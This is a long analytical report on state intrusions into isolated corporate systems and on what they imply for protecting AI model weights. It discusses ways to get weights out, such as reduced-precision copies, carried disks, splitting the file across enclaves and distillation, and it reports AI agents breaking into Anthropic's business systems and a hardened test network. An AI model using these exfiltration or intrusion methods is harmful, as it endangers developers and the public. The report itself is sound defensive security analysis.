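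Some intrusions also test isolation harder than others. A login that fails because the intruder has the wrong password shows that the system requires one, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if the intruder took over the computer of an administrator who had the right one. Cloudflare's intruder faced a harder test, apparently getting past one access list that was not working and then failing at another control. But Cloudflare does not report that the intruder ever controlled the computer or account of someone with access to the global network.

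Fast detection makes it harder to judge how well a boundary works. TeamViewer's security team caught the intruder on the first day, so the incident doesn't show whether the separation would have held for a month. At Microsoft, the group had months to use the secrets it had stolen. A list of the systems where those secrets failed to work would be more informative than anything TeamViewer could publish, and Microsoft presumably has at least part of one in its logs.

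## What the cases have in common and where they differ

There are 34 verdicts on source code, build systems, keys and live services, drawn from thirteen intrusions that began between 2009 and 2025. Many firms have several verdicts because intruders often took one asset and missed another. The words in brackets show the strength of the evidence, except for undetermined verdicts, which have no rating. A dash means the case had no verdict on that kind of asset. The verdicts exclude ordinary office material, such as TeamViewer's employee directory.

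| Intrusion | State | Separation | Source code | Build system | Keys | Live service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2009 | China | None described around the code | Outside the boundary (moderate) | – | Held (weak) | Undetermined |
| Gemalto, 2010–11 | UK and US | Separate network for keys, according to the firm | – | – | Key store held (moderate); keys in transit outside the boundary (strong for the industry, weaker for Gemalto) | – |
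| RSA, 2011 | China (reported) | Not public | – | – | SecurID file undetermined; its decryption key held (weak) | – |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Iran (suspected) | Firewalled segment in a locked room | – | – | Website keys used in place (strong); card-payment key held (moderate) | Crossed (strong) |
| Yahoo, 2014–16 | Russia | None described | Undetermined | – | – | Search servers crossed (moderate); account and login tools used in place (strong); database backup outside the boundary (weak) |
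| SolarWinds, 2019–20 | Russia | Mostly unknown | Undetermined | Crossed (very strong) | – | – |
| Microsoft, 2021–23 | China | Separate network and accounts | – | – | Undetermined | Used in place (very strong) |
| 3CX, 2022–23 | North Korea | None described behind the VPN | – | Crossed (strong) | – | – |
| F5, 2023–25 | China (reported) | "Uneven" controls, according to the firm | BIG-IP crossed (strong); NGINX held (weak) | Undetermined | Undetermined | Held (weak) |
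| Cloudflare, 2023 | Unnamed | Access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys | Outside the boundary (very strong) | Held (fairly strong) | – | Global network held (fairly strong); app marketplace crossed (strong) |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Russia | Separate accounts for production | Outside the boundary (moderate) | – | Emailed secrets outside the boundary (very strong) | Held (weak) |
| TeamViewer, 2024 | Russia | Separate servers, networks and accounts | – | – | – | Held (weak to moderate) |
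| Safe{Wallet}, 2025 | North Korea | A developer's session could change the live website | – | – | Bybit's keys used in place (very strong) | Crossed (strong) |

### Source code and live services

Intruders reached source code more often than live services. In six of the seven verdicts on code, they took it or at least got access to it, although the evidence is thinner for Yahoo and SolarWinds. The exception is F5's NGINX. In seven of the twelve verdicts on live services, the intruder got in, misused a system or took a copy of its data. These numbers are small, and if both kinds of asset were equally exposed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four.

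Comparisons within a single firm are more informative, because the same intruder faced both boundaries. At Cloudflare, at F5 and at Microsoft in 2023–24, the intruder reached source code while the main live service apparently held. There is no clear case of an intruder breaching the live service but failing to reach source code. However, only the firms themselves have said that the live service held at F5 and Microsoft.

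This is partly because far more staff need daily access to the code than to the machines that run the live service. Firms may also find it easier to admit that someone read their code than that someone got into the systems their customers depend on, which would exaggerate the difference.

In some of the reported code thefts, the intruders may only have accessed the code. SecurityWeek wrote in March 2024 that the Russian group had stolen source code from Microsoft, but Microsoft had acknowledged only that the group accessed it.

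The cases include too few build systems for a useful comparison. Intruders got into two and failed to get into Cloudflare's, and it is not known whether they entered F5's.

### Keys

The verdicts on keys are the most mixed. Isolation held in four cases, intruders used the keys where they were stored in two, the keys were outside the boundary in two, and three are undetermined. None of the eleven cases is a documented instance of an intruder breaking into a key store and copying a key from it.

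How a firm stored its keys and where it had to send them explain much of this variation. DigiNotar's website keys and Bybit's approval keys were in devices designed never to release them, and the intruders apparently had to use the keys inside those devices. Gemalto had to send its keys to customers, and GCHQ collected such keys in transit. RSA's customers also needed copies of their seeds, though it is unclear where the intruders found RSA's file. Russian hackers found secrets in Microsoft's email because customers had sent them there.

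Microsoft's signing key does not fit this pattern. No customer needed a copy, and company policy required it to stay in production, yet the intruders got a copy. The key was not stored in a device that would have prevented copying, which may be the most important difference from DigiNotar's keys.

### Permitted connections

One explanation for the failures is that intruders come in through links the firm itself allows. This fits Safe{Wallet}, where the hackers took over a developer's session, and 3CX, where they logged in to the VPN as an employee. It also fits Cloudflare's marketplace and Microsoft's test application. The intruders in the 2023–24 Microsoft attack used rights that already existed. Microsoft said the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products or services, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*.

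DigiNotar partly fits this pattern. The intruder's remote sessions passed through exceptions in its firewall, but Fox-IT could not establish how the intruder first entered the protected segment. F5's intruders reportedly got into the company through a flaw in exposed software, and their route from there to the development environment is not public. GCHQ did not need a connection into Gemalto's factories, because it intercepted keys after they had left the factories.

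Permitted connections may not explain why isolation held in some cases and failed in others, since any system that people use has them. Staff could presumably reach Cloudflare's build system too, but the intruder could not. How much one stolen login or session allows matters more. At Safe{Wallet} it was enough to change a live web page, and at DigiNotar a single administrator password gave access to every certificate authority server. Microsoft's engineers, by contrast, need a separate account and an approved request to get privileged access to production. If so, isolation will fail where one login or session gives enough access to do the damage alone. This fits the known cases reasonably well, but the accounts of SolarWinds and 3CX have too little detail to test it.

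### Copies outside the boundary

Sometimes the intruder did not need to enter the protected system because a copy of what they wanted was stored elsewhere. Yahoo's database backup, SIM keys in operators' emails and the secrets in Microsoft's mailboxes are clear examples. A stray copy is also the somewhat more likely explanation for Microsoft's stolen signing key. Microsoft searched for such a copy and found none, but acknowledged in 2024 that its investigations had revealed limitations in its tools for finding stray credentials.

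This explanation does not cover SolarWinds, 3CX, Safe{Wallet} or the false certificates at DigiNotar. In those cases, the intruder wanted to change what a system produced, so a copy of its data would not have been enough.

Google and Cloudflare kept the working originals of whole repositories on the corporate network, where many staff could reach them. This is a different problem from leaving a spare copy in the wrong place.

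### Separation weaker than its description

A fair test of this explanation requires a description of the boundary written before the breach. Few are public, because most of these firms explained how they separated production from their other systems only after they were breached.

DigiNotar comes closest to a full test because investigators could compare its network layout with the actual rules and passwords. The layout was sound, but the firewall had many exceptions and the certificate authority servers shared one set of accounts. Cloudflare had an access list that it was not enforcing, although the attempt to get through still failed. At Microsoft, a "test" application had powerful rights over corporate email, and a rule separating consumer from business keys had silently stopped working.

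The controls Microsoft listed for its production environment, such as background checks and hardware tokens, limit who can get in. If the company's leading hypothesis about its lost key is right, controls on what could leave that environment were much weaker.

The SEC made a similar accusation against SolarWinds, but no court decided whether it was true. The explanation can't be tested at Yahoo or 3CX because nobody has published a description of a boundary there to compare with the facts. TeamViewer's and Gemalto's descriptions stand only because no outsider has published evidence against them.

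### Intruders who stopped by choice

A boundary can also appear to hold because the intruder already has what they came for. GCHQ could also get SIM keys from intercepted email, but it still planned to reach Gemalto's personalisation centres. The Russian intruders at Microsoft began by reading what the company knew about them, and email was the right place to find that.

Cloudflare is the clearest exception. Its intruder tried to get into the build system, the release system and a server linked to a data centre, and failed each time. At Google, the intruders wanted activists' mail and apparently did not get it, so it is also unlikely that they stopped because they had what they wanted. TeamViewer's intruder may have wanted to go further but lacked the time.

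This explanation accounts for none of the crossings, but it weakens the "held" verdicts, most of which have no record of a failed attempt.

### Counting the verdicts

Of the 34 verdicts, ten are held, seven crossed, six outside the boundary, four used in place and seven undetermined.

Six of the ten "held" verdicts rest only on the firm's own account. They concern Google's cookie keys, RSA's decryption key, F5's NGINX and cloud services, Microsoft's customer-facing systems in 2023–24 and TeamViewer's production environment. The other four have some outside support, and concern Gemalto's key store, DigiNotar's card-payment key, and Cloudflare's build system and global network. That support is weak for Cloudflare, because the company summarised CrowdStrike's findings itself.

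Verdicts from the same breach are not independent, because catching an intruder on the first day saves every protected asset in the firm. It is therefore better to give each intrusion a single verdict, based on whether the isolation of its main protected systems held. Isolation held in five of thirteen intrusions: Google, Gemalto, Cloudflare, TeamViewer and Microsoft in 2023–24. Intruders crossed the boundary in six: DigiNotar, Yahoo, SolarWinds, 3CX, F5 and Safe{Wallet}. The RSA case and the Microsoft signing-key case are undetermined, but both firms lost the protected asset, so neither can count as a success for isolation.

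Some of these judgements are generous. Google never explained how the intruders saw data from two Gmail accounts, and Cloudflare's intruder got into the marketplace environment. A stricter reader would count only three successes. Yahoo, by contrast, counts as a failure of isolation although it seems to have had little isolation in place.

Isolation held in five of the thirteen cases (38%). The 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 68%, so these cases are consistent with isolation that usually fails or isolation that works about two times in three.

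The verdicts on Google, TeamViewer and Microsoft in 2023–24 rely only on the firms' own statements. Without these three cases, isolation held in two of ten, with an interval of 3% to 56%. F5 is still counted because it admitted the theft. Estimating a rate near 38% to within ten percentage points either way would take about 90 intrusions.

Both intervals account only for chance, and only if these intrusions are a random, independent sample of all state intrusions into firms with isolated systems. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, industry links the group that used Microsoft's stolen key to the Google and RSA intrusions as well. Russia's SVR was behind SolarWinds, Microsoft in 2023–24 and TeamViewer. Six of the thirteen intrusions therefore come from two groups, whose habits may not be typical.

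There is no clear trend over time either. Isolation held in two of the six intrusions that began before 2021 and in three of the seven that began later.

### The intrusions missing from the record

The count leaves out every theft that nobody has noticed, which makes isolation look better than it is. Microsoft learned of its stolen key only through an alert from the State Department, which relied on an extra log. If the intruders had chosen only victims without that log, Microsoft might still not know.

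Other missing cases have the opposite effect. When an intruder gets into a few office computers and no further, the firm may clean them up and tell nobody. Cloudflare and TeamViewer both published accounts of intrusions that stopped short of their main systems, but many firms would see little advantage in publishing one.

The Board wrote that Operation Aurora targeted over two dozen companies, but only the intrusion at Google is documented well enough to include in the table. Some of the other companies may have had isolated systems that kept the intruders out, or may have lost more than they discovered.

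Two invented examples show how far uneven disclosure could distort the count. Suppose isolation holds in 60 of 100 intrusions. If the public hears about a tenth of the successes and half of the failures, it sees 6 successes and 20 failures, for an apparent rate of 23%. Now suppose isolation holds in only 20 of 100. If the public hears about half of the successes but only one in eight failures, because nobody noticed the rest, it sees 10 of each. The apparent rate is then 50%, higher than in the first example even though isolation held less often. Nobody has measured the real disclosure rates, so the 38% could be too high or too low.

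### A decade inside an infrastructure operator

Investigators sometimes find an intrusion that would normally have gone unrecorded. In June 2026 the incident-response firm Sygnia published Operation Highland, an investigation into a China-linked group it calls Velvet Ant. The victim was an unnamed critical infrastructure operator, not a technology firm, so the case is not included in the count above.

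The group got into a part of the operator's network that had no direct internet connection. According to *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026), it first took over internet-facing systems, using remote-control and tunnelling tools disguised as normal processes. It then altered a web server to pass certain requests to a second compromised server, which ran a program the group had named "uptime". That program used SSH, the usual tool for managing Linux machines remotely, to log in to machines in the isolated segment and run scripts there. The group could send a command from outside as a web request and receive sensitive data in return.

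The segment that Muncaster (2026) calls air-gapped in *AI Autopsy* was not air-gapped under the definitions that Josefowitz discussed, because a server outside it could open a network connection to machines inside. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the operator had allowed that connection for its own work or the group had found a gap in the firewall. Either way, an intruder did not have to carry anything across by hand.

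Once inside, the group altered the programs that check logins. Sygnia found nine malicious versions of a module that Linux uses to verify passwords. Some accepted a secret password, and others also recorded the usernames and passwords of staff who logged in. The group also replaced parts of the SSH software to log credentials and commands, with a hidden option to exclude its own activity. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that changing passwords does not help when the attacker has altered the program that checks them.

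The evidence that the group crossed the boundary is fairly strong, since Sygnia recovered the altered programs and could reconstruct the route. But all the published accounts depend on Sygnia, and the operator's anonymity makes them hard to check. The length of the stay is less certain, because the 2016 date comes from records left by an older version of the altered SSH software, and these do not prove that the group was active in every year since.

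For most of that time, the operator could truthfully have said it had no evidence of access to its isolated network. A survey of public cases in 2025 would have omitted the intrusion or counted the operator among the firms with nothing to report.

The isolation also hindered the defenders. Machines without internet access could not download clean replacements for the altered programs, and the operator ran many versions of Linux, each of which needed a matching copy. A wrong replacement could have locked administrators out of a live system, so Sygnia built a laboratory to rehearse the repairs first.

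Velvet Ant may be an unusually hard test of isolation, because Sygnia considers this operation the group's most sophisticated so far, according to iThome's *中國駭客組織Velvet Ant滲透關鍵基礎設施，潛伏隔離網路環境近十年*. In 2025, however, Sygnia described another China-linked group, Fire Ant, that took over the software managing virtual machines and from there also reached systems "considered to be within isolated environments".

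Evidence from industrial networks in general is more favourable to isolation. SANS, a cyber-security training organisation, concluded from a 2026 report by the industrial security firm Dragos that intruders moved quickly through networks with weak segmentation. In well-designed networks, "the same intrusions were slower, louder, and easier to manage". SANS sells training in such defences, and its comparison is not controlled, because operators with well-designed networks are likely to have better monitoring too. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, told Muncaster that isolated environments need "disproportionate monitoring and validation" rather than less attention. At the infrastructure operator, the boundary forced the group to build a slow and awkward route for its commands, but someone still had to notice the traffic on it.

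## How far the record applies to isolated model weights

No public account describes any of the thirteen intruders getting near an AI model's weights. They went after keys, code, email and money. What the record implies for weights depends on how developers plan to isolate them and whether a very large file is harder to steal than a key.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the current work uses five security levels from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

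| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Main measures for the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage on dedicated machines, a restricted interface, approval by several people |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
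| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very strict rules for moving data |

A restricted interface lets researchers run or adjust a model without giving them the weights file. Confidential computing goes further, because the processor decrypts the weights only inside protected hardware, where someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. RAND also wants firms to keep few copies, since a thief can take a poorly guarded one, such as Yahoo's database backup, however well the firm protects the others.

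Even at level 5, RAND would exempt "production use" from the rule that weights stay on an isolated network, because a model that serves customers has to be online. RAND called for research into devices, such as hardware security modules (HSMs), that could run a model without releasing its weights. It considered level 5 unachievable in 2024.

The experts disagreed most about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top operations. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or infeasible.

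### Designs that exist on paper

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a much more detailed design for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and government specialists. It is a preliminary draft and mainly covers measures that take years to prepare.

The design has two boundaries. The outer one surrounds a network for developing, training and using models inside the company, with no connection to external networks. This network contains "weight enclaves", each at a single site, which run only code that the firm has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. Two people must approve critical operations on the weights.

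Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped, but the enclaves receive code and answer requests over a connection to the outer network, so they do not meet the definitions that Josefowitz discussed. The outer network comes closer to meeting them, although it can include distant offices and data centres joined by encrypted links. The draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link and leaves open whether even that is enough to stop a state.

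The hardware isn't ready either. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. An intruder might also get data out by combining operations that the firm permits individually. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

RAND has become more optimistic about one narrow use, running finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes level 5 facilities that do only this, with one-way data links and fixed software, and concludes that firms could build them now with proven technology. The restrictions make them unsuitable for most customers, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It advises starting on detailed designs and prototypes, which suggests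 that no such facility was operating in August 2026.

Official standards are also unfinished. NIST's July workshop (2026) included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3 and a data-centre framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. By 4 August NIST had released a first public draft of its own recommendations, the law firm Wiley reported in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The European standards body ETSI has published requirements for AI computing platforms, including a ban on remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. This rule would be useful at firms like DigiNotar, where administrators could open remote sessions from their desks.

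### What Anthropic reported having in place

*Activating ASL3 Protections*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in May 2025, describes working controls as well as plans. It lists more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a list of the only programs allowed on staff computers, and "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights. This is the company's own account, and Anthropic expected its first version to be imperfect.

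Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at attackers who do not work for states. Its policy covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not insiders recruited by a state, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. That essay argues that the company falls short even of this standard. Even if Anthropic met it, the company had not promised to stop an intruder like the Russian group at Microsoft, which chose its target and adapted for months.

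In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that the most advanced perhaps had some level 4 measures. The speaker had no public statements to base this on. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief later contributed to the SL5 draft. The draft says that contributors do not necessarily endorse it, so their involvement is not a commitment to build it.

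One developer says it uses two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. The level 5 network and the fully protected chips are still proposals.

### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

A file's transfer time is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The sizes below are assumptions for comparison.

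| Stolen material | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signing key | 2 kilobytes | Instant | Instant |
| Source code | 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

No practical limit on transfer speed would have protected Microsoft's signing key or the code that Cloudflare's intruder packed into archives. Model weights are much larger, so a limit could lengthen their theft from hours to months. The limit works even if nobody notices the intruder, as long as the intruder cannot change it, which is why Thiergart and colleagues want it built into hardware.

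Limiting the link so that stealing one terabyte takes 93 days is not enough on its own. Espionage intruders stayed for a median of 122 days in Mandiant's 2025 cases, and those in the Brickstorm campaign stayed for an average of 393 days, long enough to remove about 4.2 terabytes at the link's full capacity. Cutting the limit to a tenth of a megabit per second would extend the theft of one terabyte to about two and a half years, by which time the model would probably be well out of date.

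The thief can also shrink the file by storing the model's numbers with less precision. Engineers routinely do this to save memory, though it lowers quality somewhat. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 would cut the transfer from 93 days to 23. A stolen model could realistically take this form, since the French developer Mistral confirmed in 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked a reduced-precision version of one of its models.

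A service with many users needs a much faster link. If 100,000 people each receive ten words a second, at about six bytes a word, their answers alone need 48 megabits per second. An intruder could send out a terabyte at that speed in under two days. The firm could divide its users among many enclaves, each with a lower limit, but it would have more copies of the model to guard, and an intruder in several enclaves could take a different part of the file from each. The SL5 draft acknowledges that its limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

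A limit on network transfers also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and a terabyte fits on a very small one. The SL5 design requires staff to carry encrypted disks between enclaves when a transfer is too large for the link. GCHQ collected SIM keys in transit where the encryption was weak or missing. Properly encrypted disks would be far safer, but the firm would have to protect the decryption keys separately, and those are small enough to send out over any link.

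### Weights compared with keys and code

Weights resemble keys in one respect and source code in another.

| | Signing key | Source code | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the firm needs it | A few signing devices or servers | Repository, build system and developers' computers | Every group of machines that runs the model |
| Who has to read it | Nobody | Developers, daily | Few people, though researchers use the model daily |
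| What the owner can do after a theft | Replace the key | Repair the flaws a thief might find | Very little |

RAND argues that most researchers can work without reading the whole weights file, so a firm can put an interface in front of it, as an HSM does for a key. Google could not do this with its login code, because developers had to read and edit it. But an HSM holds a tiny secret and performs one simple operation, whereas a model has to be loaded into the memory of many powerful processors. Some research, such as studying the model's internal workings or training it further, also needs direct access to the weights.

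The biggest difference between keys and weights is that a developer can't revoke stolen weights. Microsoft ended the forgeries of 2023 by invalidating one key, but a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's servers for as long as it is useful. The main safeguards that the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended for keys, such as frequent replacement and a database of issued tokens, have no equivalent for weights. A firm therefore relies much more heavily on isolation to protect its weights than to protect its keys.

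Thieves may also not need to steal the weights if they can learn how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey an important research idea. It recommends dividing such knowledge among groups of staff so that few people hold all of it. Limits on data transfer speed don't protect against the theft of ideas, though the thief would still need the computing power and data to train a model.

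### The case for isolation

Some boundaries have stopped intruders. Cloudflare's build system and network configuration withstood attempts by an intruder already inside the company, and DigiNotar's card-payment key stayed safe while an intruder controlled the server beside it. These successes were small, however. Cloudflare's intruder could use a compromised server for less than two days, whereas the SL5 draft assumes an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Nothing in the public record tests a boundary against an operation of that size.

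The plan also depends on the firm keeping every copy of the weights inside its isolated environment. The breaches give reason to doubt that this is possible, since six of the 34 verdicts concern material that was outside the boundary. A terabyte of weights is easier to search for and harder to copy by accident than a key, which could be in a memory snapshot, an email or a support ticket. But firms sometimes give copies to outsiders. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked and could not be recovered, and cites reports about Meta and Mistral. Meta had already sent its model to outside researchers, and Mistral's leaked through a customer, so neither leak required anyone to get past the developer's isolation.

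Another claim in favour is that a strong boundary slows intruders and makes them easier to detect, which gives defenders time to catch them. How much this helps depends heavily on the defenders. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two exercises in which CISA's testers got into a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly detected and isolated them, but the government organisation failed to act on its alerts. Velvet Ant's route into the infrastructure operator was slow and awkward, yet nobody stopped the group for years.

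Theft may be harder to catch in an AI data centre than in an office. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data, and that firms will hesitate to shut down machines whose time is so expensive. RSA's employee interrupted the theft of the SecurID file by shutting down production, a decision that an AI developer in the middle of a training run might put off. A tight limit on outbound bandwidth would also help with detection, because at 1 megabit per second no more than about 11 gigabytes can leave in a day, which is little enough to store and inspect.

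### The case against isolation

State intruders crossed the boundary in six of the thirteen intrusions, and critics can reasonably expect them to do so again for something as valuable as a leading model. But the six include Yahoo and 3CX, where nobody has described much of a boundary, and none of the firms is known to have had a hardware limit on outgoing data. With such a limit, an intruder who crossed into a weight enclave could still need months to get the file out. DigiNotar is the most worrying precedent, because files left its most protected segment through an exception someone had made in the firewall. That supports applying the limit to every outgoing connection, including the ones the firm trusts.

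The boundary also has to allow sessions for researchers who use a model every day, and at Safe{Wallet} one developer's session was enough to change the live website. The proposed two-person approval would make a single stolen login much less useful, but it would not necessarily stop a deception like the one at Bybit. The second person approving a transfer of weights should therefore see its actual destination and size on a separate system.

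Isolation is often weaker in practice than in design, as DigiNotar's firewall exceptions and Microsoft's missing key check illustrate. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the security firm Forescout found industrial and medical devices often shared a network segment with other equipment. AI developers could do better with a new facility than hospitals and factories do with old ones. They could also test its isolation, and both RAND and the SL5 draft call for regular attempts to get data out. Until a developer publishes the results of such tests, outsiders can judge its isolation only from the description.

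Commercial use is the hardest objection to answer, because a developer earns money by putting its model online and the strictest designs take it off the internet. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this conflict by designing mainly for a company that uses its models for internal research, which they expect to produce a growing share of the value. RAND's inference centres accept only a few kinds of customers. For a model that serves the general public, isolation means something closer to level 3 or 4, with the weights on many machines behind busy connections. Those conditions are much more like the ones in which state intruders succeeded.

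### Copying a model through its answers

At DigiNotar, the intruder used an HSM to issue false certificates without taking the key. An attacker can do the equivalent to a model by collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. This gives the attacker part of what makes the weights valuable without taking the weights themselves.

The comparison with signatures is inexact, because an attacker cannot reconstruct a key from stolen signatures but can use a model's answers to make an approximate, though usually weaker, copy of its abilities. RAND therefore treats collecting answers as a separate route to the model that protecting the file does not block.

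Limits on transfer speed barely hinder an attacker who collects a model's answers. A million answers of 1,000 words each come to about 6 gigabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second link could carry in about 13 hours. If the developer sells access, the attacker doesn't have to break in. RAND's measures include limiting requests per login, but an attacker can open many accounts.

The SL5 network would exclude paying customers, so only staff and intruders could collect answers. Its draft also suggests removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. The stated purpose is to save bandwidth, but this would also deny anyone training a copycat model some of the most useful material.

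### Intrusions at AI developers

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023 and taken details of the company's AI technology from an online forum for employees. According to the report's unnamed sources, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. It told its staff in April 2023 but did not announce the theft publicly.

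The forum and the research ideas that staff discussed there were outside any boundary around the weights. There is no report that the hacker tried to reach the weights, so this boundary is untested, like TeamViewer's.

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. They exploited flaws in other companies' business software, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026). The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting. The agents reached meeting records, salaries, job offers and staff chats about advanced AI models.

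Anthropic confirmed access to a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the researchers had not touched the weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the rules of the company's programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum.

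Anthropic also said that Cathedral spent several days trying to break into the company's own software before turning to outside products. If so, this case includes a failed attempt, unlike most of the cases judged "held". But the attempt was on Anthropic's software in general, and no account describes one on the systems that hold the weights. Cathedral was working under a programme that invites outsiders to find flaws, so it had good reason to stop once it had proved access. A state intruder would have gone further, perhaps using the staff chats to learn who worked with the weights, as the Aurora group looked for the developers of Google's login program.

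Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems is difficult for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed it better. The firm permits these connections and so depends on the security of each supplier. Isolating the weights is useful because this part of a company is so hard to secure, provided that no such application connects to the weight environment.

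### AI attackers and segmented networks

Every intruder in the record was a person or a team with limited time and attention. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test in which AI models carried out the whole intrusion. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

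The test network was more like the environments in this record than most test networks are. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, it had separate sets of accounts for the corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and encrypted or signed internal traffic. The designers had not planted a way in. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research systems' main administrator. The models formed hypotheses about the software, designed experiments and built their own tools.

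Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. This implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 78% under the same conditions. The model needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. A thousand attempts would cost roughly $168,000, a trivial sum for an intelligence agency.

The conditions favoured the attacker, however. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their traffic as internal and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is therefore better evidence against separate accounts and hardened servers than against network separation.

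The data the models were after was also tiny. A scrambled Windows password is 16 bytes long and would pass through any link immediately. Administrator rights would help a thief find and read the weights, but would not raise a link's speed limit if that limit is built into hardware the administrator cannot reconfigure.

The test makes past success rates a poorer guide to the future, because they come from a time when a skilled intrusion needed scarce experts. It also weakens the distinction between state and non-state attackers that Anthropic's 2025 controls relied on. The controls covered states only when they used untargeted techniques rather than new attack chains, and the models in the test devised new techniques for a few hundred dollars. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach that level and similarly warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers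 with few resources.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite". A small enclave for model weights that runs very little software would presumably be closer in difficulty to an Elite target than to an ordinary company network.

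Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the AISI result by urging organisations to reassess their resilience. A more relevant test for weights would have the models try to move a terabyte through a narrow, hardware-limited link while a security team tried to detect them.
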